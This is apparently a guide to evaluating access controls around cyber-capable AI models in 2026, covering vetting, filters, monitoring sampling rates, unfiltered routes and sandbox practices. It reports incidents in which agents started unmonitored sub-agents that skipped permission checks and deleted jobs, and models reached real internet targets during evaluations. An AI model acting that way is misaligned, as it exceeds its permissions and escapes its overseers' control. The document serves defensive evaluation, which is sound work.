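# How to evaluate the access regime around an AI model

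## What an access regime is, and why testing the model does not test it

An access regime is the set of rules, checks and technical controls that govern who can use an AI model and how. It includes the application form and its review, logins, filters on requests and answers, usage caps, the review of logs and the means of revoking access. Most people who use a chatbot encounter a simple version, with an account, a usage limit and an occasional refusal. In 2026 the companies with the strongest models built much more extensive ones, chiefly because their models had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. People who repair these flaws ask a model for much the same things as people who exploit them.

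A capability test records what a model does when a tester gives it a task. It does not record who else could give the model that task, or what would happen to them afterwards. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, states that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone". They also depend on attackers' motives and resources, on how developers build the model into applications, and on society's defences. NIST added that few techniques existed for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions.

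### From structured access to the programmes of 2026

The idea predates the present programmes. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described a way of deploying AI in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets users do some things with it but not others. The early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web page or a programming interface (API).

Shevlane distinguished two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what purpose and with which capabilities. A developer can build them into the software or the procedures around it, for instance by refusing access to anyone who wants to use a language model for medical diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy.

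Withholding part of the software is a poor way to control access to a model, as Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT showed. Its makers published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text because they worried about offensive output. Users could not generate text unless they found replacement code online, which gave them the full model.

OpenAI applied the idea to cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a pilot that gave security professionals fuller use of the company's models based on their identity. OpenAI's reason was that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from someone about to patch the code or someone about to attack it, and filters that cannot tell the two apart hinder legitimate work. On 14 April it extended the pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, with a more permissive model,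 GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

A week earlier, Anthropic had gone further and withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access only to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.

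In June the US government intervened in who could use new AI models. On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. Three days later a White House directive barred foreign nationals from using either, and Anthropic paused both for everybody, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. The company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that officials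 were picking companies one by one: "No law. No process. No oversight."

The approvals did not last in that form. Fable 5 came back, and GPT-5.6 Sol is now one of the general models that OpenAI offers with standard safeguards. The companies expanded their own programmes. In August OpenAI divided its programme, by then called Daybreak, into a Blue and a Red tier (*Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*). The same month, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 was available inside a security product, Claude Security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). On 6 October Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the highest. On 5 November OpenAI announced the newest addition, GPT-6 Cyber, for a limited number of Red customers, with extra identity and account-security requirements,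 according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026).

| Tier, late 2026 | Who can apply | What approval changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval |
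| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Fewer blocks on work such as incident response and malware analysis |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Fewer blocks on authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Fewer blocks on authorised testing of critical infrastructure |

Washington still has a hand in the last of these, since Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

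### One request, part by part

Suppose a small penetration-testing firm, which breaks into systems with their owners' permission, wants Claude Mythos to prove that a flaw in the firm's own software is exploitable. Under the early December 2026 rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, this work falls under the Red Team tier.

First, an administrator applies on the firm's behalf, submitting its legal name, address and registration number, a description of its work, and supporting evidence. A small firm without an industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent work sample or client reference. The application determines which account and which tier are under consideration. Approval does not extend to the firm's other accounts.

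In vetting, reviewers compare that file with records they can check for themselves, then approve the application, reject it or grant a lower tier of access. Anthropic aims to answer within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access. Unsuccessful applicants may reapply after seven days.

Once Anthropic approves the firm, the firm needs a credential, which ties the approval to particular people and machines. At each sign-in, the system checks the user's proof of identity and either admits or refuses them. Much of the control now passes to the firm, whose administrator adds the users, all of whom must belong to the team named in the application. The firm also attests that it runs background checks, uses sign-in methods that resist phishing and controls its own devices. An attestation is only the firm's word, so an evaluator has to look inside the firm to learn whether the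 background checks happen.

The exemption determines which filters apply to a user. It depends on the account's tier and sometimes on a setting in the request. Anthropic's exemption loosens only the cybersecurity filters. The biology filters are unchanged, and extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier. OpenAI requires the user to switch Daybreak on. With its earlier models, programmers who omitted the setting got the highest tier their account allowed, but from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards they get standard refusals. Such a change of default alters what each user can get from a model, but no benchmark would detect it.

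The request then reaches the real-time filter, a classifier (a separate AI system) that reads the request, the answer or both and lets them through or blocks them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a common two-stage design for a hypothetical developer. One classifier rejects harmful requests before the model runs, and a second reads the request and answer together before the user sees anything. At launch, Fable 5 had a third possible outcome, in which a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The model's own training to refuse works alongside the filter, but it is part of the model and remains wherever the model is used.

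The rate limit uses a running count of an account's use to determine whether it may send more. On Anthropic's Max and Ultra subscriptions, for example, Mythos and Fable models together may use up to half of the weekly allowance. Subscribers can buy credits to continue, so this limit works more like a price than a safety cap. The seat limit is stricter. If the firm in the example exceeds its limit of 75 users, all its workspaces lose the exemption until the number comes down.

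Offline monitoring begins after the answer has gone out. A reviewer examines stored traffic and automated flags and decides whether the use looks like misuse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless alone. Offline monitoring has gaps because some organisations are exempt from retention, which leaves Anthropic's reviewers no stored traffic to read, and because Amazon's Bedrock platform does not yet support human review of flags.

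The last part is revocation. After a finding from monitoring, a tip from outside or, as in June, a government order, the provider decides whether the account keeps its access, gets narrower access or loses access entirely. Anthropic reserves the right to do any of these at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies. The exposure window is the time from the first misuse until access ends. Revocation also depends on the earlier parts. In the design by Clymer and colleagues, one purpose of identity checks is to stop a banned user from opening another account.

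### One model behind two regimes

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show most clearly why a model's score cannot settle how risky its deployment is. In its system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic calls them "two configurations" of a single new model. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the tasks. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, with those classifiers lifted, had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Anthropic also planned a third configuration for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on.

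Even a score for each configuration leaves out most of the regime. If Anthropic had offered Mythos 5, exactly as Glasswing members had it, to anyone who ticked a box marked "security professional", every benchmark result would have stayed the same. But the expected harm would have risen, perhaps steeply, because the users would have included criminals.

The US government's decision of 26 June fits this reading. It let the version with fewer filters return to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers while the version with more filters stayed offline. Both versions had the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which make up the model itself), so the weights could not justify treating them differently. The versions differed in their filters and in who could use them.

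The Fable 5 result is also limited because nobody in those evaluations was trying to evade the filters. Anthropic tested for that separately. An outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards on practically any request, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Both exercises provide evidence about the filter, but not about vetting or revocation.

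Better filters would not remove the need for the other parts. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that any line a developer draws for refusals will block some legitimate users and let some adversaries through, because the same words can be harmless from one person and harmful from another. A system that guesses the user's situation from the request is easy to fool, since the user writes the request. The paper proposes classifying content by risk and then checking it against facts about the user that are harder to fake, such as an institutional affiliation. That seems right, but the approach can work only as well as the verification of those facts.

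### When the regime matters little

An access regime matters little if the model cannot do the dangerous task. The developer can then argue that the model lacks the ability, and a capability test is the right evidence for that claim. The argument needs care when users can combine the model with other tools. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross its risk threshold, but cited uncertainty about such combinations as a reason for a phased release.

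A related case is a model that gives attackers nothing they don't already have. NIST's guideline counts only marginal risk, the risk a model adds. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, argued against the shutdown of Fable 5 on these grounds. After reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research on the model, he told reporters that he had found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, taking Fable 5 offline improved safety very little.

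Publishing a model's weights also undoes its access regime, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without an account, a filter or a log, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Shevlane pointed out that the developer cannot reverse the release, because nobody can recall the copies others have made.

Theft also removes the access regime for whoever holds the stolen copy. An evaluator can easily draw the wrong conclusion in this case, because the regime around the official service would still work and every test of it would give the same result as before.

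### Three rates

Vetting, filters and monitoring all sort people or requests into suspect and not suspect, and three numbers describe how well they do it. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that a check catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, which depends on the population rather than the check.

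A hypothetical example shows why the base rate, detection rate and false-positive rate all matter. If 10 of 10,000 applicants intend harm, the base rate is 0.1%. A review with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate would stop nine of those 10, but also about 500 honest applicants, so fewer than one in 50 of the people it rejects would intend harm. If the base rate were 1%, that share would rise to about one in six or seven, with the same detection and false-positive rates.

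Published figures often measure something related to one of these rates rather than the rate itself. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, counting harmful and harmless sessions together. If nearly all sessions are harmless, this figure puts a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate per session. It gives no information about the detection rate. It is also an average over all users. At launch, Fable 5 handed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would have been switched to Opus 4.8 far more often than a lawyer.

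### The UK institute's five steps

The most widely usable procedure for this kind of testing comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State the requirements. The developer turns a policy such as "users may not mount cyberattacks with the model" into a claim about what the safeguards must prevent, and names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
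2. Write down the safeguards plan. It can include system safeguards, which keep someone who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model; access safeguards, which keep threat actors out altogether; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective over time.
3. Gather and document evidence that the safeguards suffice, for example from red-teaming (paid or invited attempts to defeat them), with third parties either collecting the evidence or assessing it.
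4. Plan regular reassessment, because new ways round a safeguard appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and preferably show that justification to outsiders for criticism.

Most parts of an access regime fit in the second step. Application, vetting, credentials and revocation are access safeguards, and the real-time filter is a system safeguard. Offline monitoring is a maintenance safeguard when it finds a new attack that the developer can then block. A rate limit could be either an access safeguard or a system safeguard. The exemption has no obvious place, because it deliberately removes a system safeguard for someone whom an access safeguard has let in. A developer that evaluates access and system safeguards separately, each against its own requirement, could meet both requirements and still not know what a dishonest customer with an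 exemption can do. The AI Security Institute also excludes protection against model theft from its principles.

Clymer and colleagues worked through all five steps for an imaginary AI assistant, and their choices show how much the first step determines. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who faces the full set of safeguards. They test account bans separately from the other safeguards, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time probing the filters. In their design, identity checks mainly make it harder for someone to return after a ban. The example leaves out vetted professionals with loosened filters, who are the typical users of the 2026 programmes. It also leaves out anyone who reaches the model through a staff tool or a contractor's account, because it covers only the safeguards that a developer puts on the assistant's API.

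## Finding every route to the model

A filter protects a model only on the routes where it runs, so an evaluation of an access regime should start by establishing which controls operate on which routes. A red team can spend a thousand hours testing the public app and learn a lot about how hard the filter is to defeat, without discovering that another group of users reaches the model without going through it.

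This happened at Anthropic. Its first *Risk Report* (February 2026), a periodic assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, listed filters against chemical and biological weapons among the company's protections and noted that bug bounties and other red-teaming had tested them. The second *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that the biological filters had been off for about 50,000 contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

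### Listing the routes

The method begins with an inventory. For a large developer it will have at least seven entries.

| Route | Who chooses the individual users | What may differ from the public app |
|---|---|---|
| Public app | The developer | (the standard for comparison) |
| API | The customer | Some customers are exempt from log retention |
| Cloud resellers | The reseller and its customers | Some review functions may be missing |
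| Staff tools | The developer, as employer | Monitoring may read only a sample |
| Contractors | The vendor that hires them | Accounts may carry settings meant for staff |
| Outside testers | The testing organisation | The developer reduces filters on purpose |
| Exempt customers | The customer's administrator | The developer loosens filters by tier |

On most of these routes, someone other than the developer chooses who uses the model. The inventory should at least record who makes that choice, and tests of vetting can assess how well they make it.

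People may forget some routes, so it is safer to build the list from records of what a route needs to work, such as API keys, sign-in accounts, vendor contracts and the configuration of the servers that run the model. An evaluator can ask for every key that worked at any time in the past year and trace each one to an owner and a purpose. The evaluator then lists any key without an owner as a separate route.

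Most routes need several entries, because controls can vary with the model and the account's settings. A company with seven routes, five models and three levels of exemption has up to 105 combinations, and any one of them could lack a control that the others have.

Programs can also open routes to a model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes a case at Anthropic. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff discovered the problem. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An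 inventory that listed only the employee and the staff tool would have missed these additional agents, including the one that deleted the jobs.

### Sending marked requests

The evaluator then sends a test request down every route on the list. The request has to be harmless, easy to find afterwards and certain to trigger the filter if the filter is on. Antivirus engineers have long used a similar test, the EICAR file, which contains a short harmless string that antivirus products are designed to detect as if it were a virus. An AI developer could set its filter to block an agreed nonsense phrase and add a different serial number to each copy of the phrase.

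Such a phrase tests whether the filter is running, not whether it recognises a dangerous request. It can also mislead if the rule for the phrase is in separate software from the classifier, because the phrase might then be blocked on a route where the classifier is off. A sensible tester would also try some innocent requests that the classifier wrongly blocks on the public app, to see whether it blocks them on other routes.

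For each request, the evaluator checks three things:

1. Did the filter block the request, or the answer, before the user received anything?
2. Does the log contain the request, under the right account and route?
3. Did a flag reach whoever reviews flags?

The review queue may be empty because users are behaving well or because a fault has disabled both the filter and the recording of flags, so checking only the queue would be a mistake.

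The requests should go through the kind of account that the route's ordinary users have, since a testing account may have special settings. The developer needs to repeat the test whenever it adds a model, a vendor or a setting. Once the phrase is agreed, a program can easily run the test every day.

Offline monitoring is harder to test because it often reads only a sample of requests, so a marked request that nobody reviews may not have been sampled. The August *Risk Report* gives sampling rates for Anthropic's internal traffic. The last column of the table below is a calculation of how many marked requests a tester would need for a 95% chance that the monitor reads at least one. If the monitor samples a share *s* of requests independently, the number is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *s*), rounded up.

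| Internal traffic at Anthropic | Share monitored | Marked requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended thinking, from the most common agent software | All | 1 |
| Potentially impactful actions by common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Other answers with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, inconsistently | about 15,000 |

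These rates apply to most internal users, not all. Anthropic also leaves some non-coding use out of the monitoring entirely, though it logs most of that use. Marked requests sent through this unmonitored traffic would never produce a hit. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects to leaving any category unread, because a developer cannot foresee everything that might happen there. He would give every output, however harmless it looks, a small random chance of review. This would also let a tester measure the review rate across all traffic.

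### Reconciling the logs with other records

Marked requests test only the routes on the list. To find others, an evaluator can compare the safety logs with records kept for other purposes. A finance department counts tokens, the fragments of text in which developers measure use, to send bills. Engineers count processor hours to plan capacity, and a request uses processor time even if it is missing from the safety logs.

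Suppose the servers produced 1,000 billion tokens in a month and the logs of all the listed routes account for 985 billion. The other 15 billion might come from test jobs that nobody counts as use, a metering error, or a route missing from the list. The evaluator checks these explanations until few tokens remain unexplained.

Even a small share of unexplained tokens can hide misuse, because misuse needs so little traffic. If 0.1% of a trillion tokens stayed unexplained, that would be a billion tokens, or 100,000 conversations of 10,000 tokens each. Reconciling token totals can reveal a whole department or vendor that nobody listed. It is unlikely to reveal one person with a stolen key, whose requests may well appear in the logs under the owner's name. To find that person, the evaluator has to compare each key's use with what its owner was supposed to be doing.

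Evaluators can also compare the number of requests served on each route with the number of filter decisions recorded for it. If a filter examines every request, the two counts should match. A route with a million requests and no filter decisions either has no working filter or has no record of what the filter did. Both are coverage failures, and the comparison reveals them even if every configuration file shows the filter as on.

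### Why the weakest route matters more than the average

Small gaps in coverage have large effects. Suppose that 99% of harmful attempts meet a filter that lets through 1 in 1,000, while the other 1% arrive by a route with no filter. To keep the sum simple, leave out the model's own refusals, so that every unfiltered attempt succeeds. The overall success rate is then

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099,

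or about 1.1%, eleven times the rate that a test of the filter would give. The open route carries one attempt in a hundred and supplies 0.01 / 0.01099, about 91%, of the successes.

By the same calculation, making the filter ten times better would reduce overall success only from 1.10% to 1.01%, while putting the existing filter on the open route would reduce it to 0.1%.

This calculation assumes that attackers stay on the same route, but they have no reason to. Someone who fails on the public app can look for another way in, and someone who already knows about the open route will start there and succeed every time. The 1.1% is an average over attackers whose chance of success is 0.1% and attackers whose chance is 100%, so no attacker has a 1.1% chance. If a share *k* of attackers can find and use the open route, overall success becomes *k* + 0.001 × (1 − *k*). With *k* at 10%, that is 10.1%,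 and the quality of the filter barely affects it.

An evaluator should therefore report the weakest route separately from the average and say how hard it is to reach, because the weakest route alone can exaggerate the danger. An unfiltered tool that only three closely supervised engineers can use is a smaller problem than an unfiltered platform that someone could reach by taking a job with one of its vendors. For most routes, nobody has measured this difficulty, and *k* is a guess.

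Still, there are reasons to expect attackers to shift to other routes. thezvi writes that if somebody claimed to have got around Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had used a route without classifiers instead of a jailbreak. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* similarly says that the company expects theft of model weights to become more attractive as stricter customer checks and other defences make the legitimate routes harder to abuse.

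### Eleven months without filters

The contractors in Anthropic's case worked on its human feedback platforms, where people hired through outside vendors talk with models and rate the answers. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers blocked nothing on these platforms until April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model, while a minority could only rate a fixed set of answers.

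The cause was a setting that Anthropic had intended for internal use. It turned off the blocking and stopped flags from being logged. Traffic that the classifiers would have flagged "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so nobody could find it later without going back to the raw transcripts.

Vetting did not make up for the missing filters. Anthropic left it to the vendors, and said that many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1, the less demanding of Anthropic's two chemical and biological threats, covers individuals or small groups with limited resources who try to obtain known kinds of weapon. Anthropic added in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. The February report had listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the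 protections against this threat, but Anthropic had vetted none of the 50,000 people who had an exemption.

To find out what had happened, Anthropic ran another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message that people had sent on the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure;
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming;
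- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

That result is fairly reassuring. The scan was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed, and it covered all the messages instead of a sample. But the result depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed, and people can't learn that by reading the ones it flagged. To estimate the number, they would have to read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

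Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It cites the results of the scan and argues that meaningful help towards a biological weapon would take sustained interaction over weeks, whereas most of the conversations were short. thezvi doubts the general premise, because a person who already has most of what they need may be stuck on one problem that a single exchange could solve. The platform's figures also weaken the argument a little. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, so many people evidently came back repeatedly, and short conversations can add up to long use. A count of risky exchanges per person would be better evidence than the length of each conversation.

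Anthropic said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also revised its February assessment, which had rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It has raised its rating of the February risk to low, because the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Because the platforms were missing from the inventory, the written safety argument was also incomplete.

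Sending one marked request from an ordinary contractor's account, or counting flags by route, would have exposed the fault on any day of those eleven months. Some of these contractors were red-teamers whose job was to write dangerous requests, so zero flags on their platform could not have been right.

### The API key and the April reports

In April 2026, the month Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, the press reported that unauthorised people were using the model. The August *Risk Report* describes an incident that sounds much the same. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work.

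The path was open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the path the same day. According to The Next Web, nobody obtained model weights or customer data or broke into the company's core networks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk of biological misuse to be low. thezvi agreed, and worried more that someone might have used the answers to train a rival model.

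The press reports and the API-key incident may well be the same event, since both involve unauthorized use of the same model in the same month. However, neither The Next Web nor the two blogs connect them, and a model in such demand could have leaked twice in one month. For now, a careful incident list would include the API-key incident as the one confirmed case and note that the April reports may describe the same incident.

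The API-key incident and the missing filters both arose on the vendors' platforms, but they were different faults, and Anthropic lists them separately. The missing filters affected tens of thousands of people doing work that vendors had assigned them, while the key gave a few people unintended access. Testing the filters on contractor accounts would have revealed that they were missing, but it would not have revealed the problem with the key. To find that, someone would have had to notice that a key issued for one job was being used to call models the job did not need.

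### Outside testers

The developer deliberately reduces or turns off filters for outside testers so that they can measure what the model can do. Coverage then depends on whether other controls are running in the filters' place, and in the summer of 2026 they often were not.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without cyber safeguards in an environment operated by a third party, and a misconfiguration had given them internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. It had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model took action against real targets on the internet. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and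 two from GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company spent the spring strengthening its defences but overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but its automated reviews mostly covered only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It also relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

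Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- **Isolation.** By default the evaluation runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside it. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
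- **A trial escape.** The model first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to get out, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Ideally this happens inside a second sandbox.
- **A solvable task.** The tester confirms that the model can complete the challenge in principle. Agents that face a broken task tend to look for other ways round it, sometimes outside the exercise.
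- **A stated scope.** Every prompt lists the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and gives the boundaries as instructions. In the July incidents the prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false and may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

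Verifying the sandbox before every evaluation, as instructed, is a small coverage test. Much as with a marked request, the tester can send a message from inside the sandbox to a harmless outside address that they control, and if it arrives, the sandbox is open.

The practices apply in full where partners run cyber evaluations with their own software. They do not apply to customers of models with standard safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. At the end of August, Anthropic was still preparing companion practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, so those partners were using a similarly unfiltered model before equivalent rules existed for them.

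Anthropic also had to establish how many such evaluations there had been. Its July disclosure followed a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked what period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether a search found few incidents because few had happened or because the search was too narrow. In September, Anthropic reported a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that this search identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations.

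## Testing the vetting of users

Reviewers can mistakenly admit someone who means harm or refuse someone who does not. Refused applicants sometimes complain, so a developer hears about a few of its wrongful refusals, but an attacker who gets in has good reason to keep quiet. To find out how often attackers get in, an evaluator usually has to send in their own applicants. Where a vendor does the vetting, as on Anthropic's feedback platforms, the vendor's vetting needs the same test.

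### What the developers check

When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, teams that wanted the most permissive models could only express interest in an invitation-only programme. For individuals, OpenAI now uses the verification company Persona to help decide whether an account belongs to a real person doing legitimate security work, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. The process includes a government identity document, know-your-customer checks like those banks run, and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

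Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a cryptographic credential that stays on a physical device such as a key that plugs into a laptop. Members who do not set one up return to default access, according to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that develops passkey standards.

The passkey rule works through an account setting that is not available for company-managed accounts, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* help page. For Daybreak Red, TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a product directory entry, lists the requirements as single sign-on and multi-factor authentication, both through the organisation's own identity provider. Some kinds of multi-factor authentication, such as codes sent by text message, are open to phishing, so an evaluator should ask which kind each customer uses.

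Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program focuses more on the organisation. The penetration-testing firm in the earlier example had to supply records, work samples and attestations.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Government identity document | A real person is behind the account | Why that person wants access |
| Business registration and public records | The organisation exists | What it will do with the model |
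| Certificates, work samples, references | The applicant has done such work before | Whether the next job has the owner's permission |
| Stated purpose | The applicant has made a promise | Whether the promise is true |
| Attested security practice | The firm has accepted responsibility | Whether it does what it attested |
| Hardware passkey | Whoever signs in has the registered device | Whether the owner lent it to someone |

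Most of these checks concern identity, and proof of identity is weak evidence of intent. A criminal with a genuine passport and no record will pass an identity check. The check still has some value because it makes a ban harder to escape and gives the police a name, which may deter some people from applying. Evidence of skill can even indicate greater risk, since a certificate in offensive security shows that the holder could do more damage than a novice.

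A long record of finding flaws and getting them fixed is better evidence, because it is hard to fake. OpenAI's cybersecurity grants are meant for teams that have already done such work on open-source software and critical infrastructure. But a vetting programme that required such a record would exclude everyone at the start of their career.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Suppose a developer had a direct test of users' intent. US security agencies have used such a test, the polygraph, for decades, and the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) shows how it performs when very few of the people tested are guilty. The Council's committee imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The committee thought this more accurate than the evidence justified.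 It calculated the results for two thresholds; the last two rows below are derived from its figures.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies among those who fail | 1 in 201 | about 1 in 20 |
| Spies among those who pass | about 1 in 4,200 | about 1 in 1,240 |

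If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of people failing the test who are spies is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

At the sensitive threshold, *b* is 0.001, *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 1,598 / 9,990, or 0.16, so only about 0.5% of the employees who fail the test are spies. A spy is five times as likely to fail as an innocent employee, but there are 999 innocent employees for every spy.

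An evaluator should disregard any overall accuracy figure for vetting and ask for the two error rates separately. The strict threshold looks much better on overall accuracy, classifying more than 99.5% of the 10,000 people correctly, but a test that passed everybody would score 99.9%. The bottom row of the table is also worth asking for, because the people who pass are the ones who get access. Before the test, one employee in 1,000 was a spy, and the strict threshold lowers that only to about one in 1,240 among those who pass.

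Moving from the strict threshold to the sensitive one catches six more spies and fails 1,559 more innocent people, or about 260 for each extra spy. The move is worthwhile only if missing a spy does more than 260 times as much harm as failing an innocent person. It might well be worthwhile for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but it almost certainly isn't for a slightly more permissive coding assistant.

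Vetting users for an AI programme is probably harder than the committee's example. Nearly all the research it reviewed concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where the examinee knew exactly what the question referred to. Screening job applicants means predicting future conduct from a different kind of past conduct, and an AI developer vetting users has the same problem. The committee also warned that people with a strong motive and enough resources may learn to beat the test.

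A developer that doubts an applicant can check further by phoning the employer on a number it has found for itself, speaking to a client or arranging a visit. Doctors can likewise follow a crude screening test with a better one, but the committee found no such follow-up for the polygraph. Suppose a follow-up check catches 90% of the spies it examines and wrongly accuses 2% of the innocent. If investigators used it on the 1,606 people who failed at the sensitive threshold, they would expect to catch about seven spies and wrongly accuse about 32 innocent employees. The strict threshold catches two spies and fails 39 innocent employees. The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes, and a good cover story might defeat both.

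Nobody knows the base rate of malicious applicants to Daybreak or the Cyber Verification Program. Test applicants partly solve this problem because the tester knows what each one intends. The share of a given kind of malicious test applicant that reviewers refuse is the detection rate for that kind, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the base rate.

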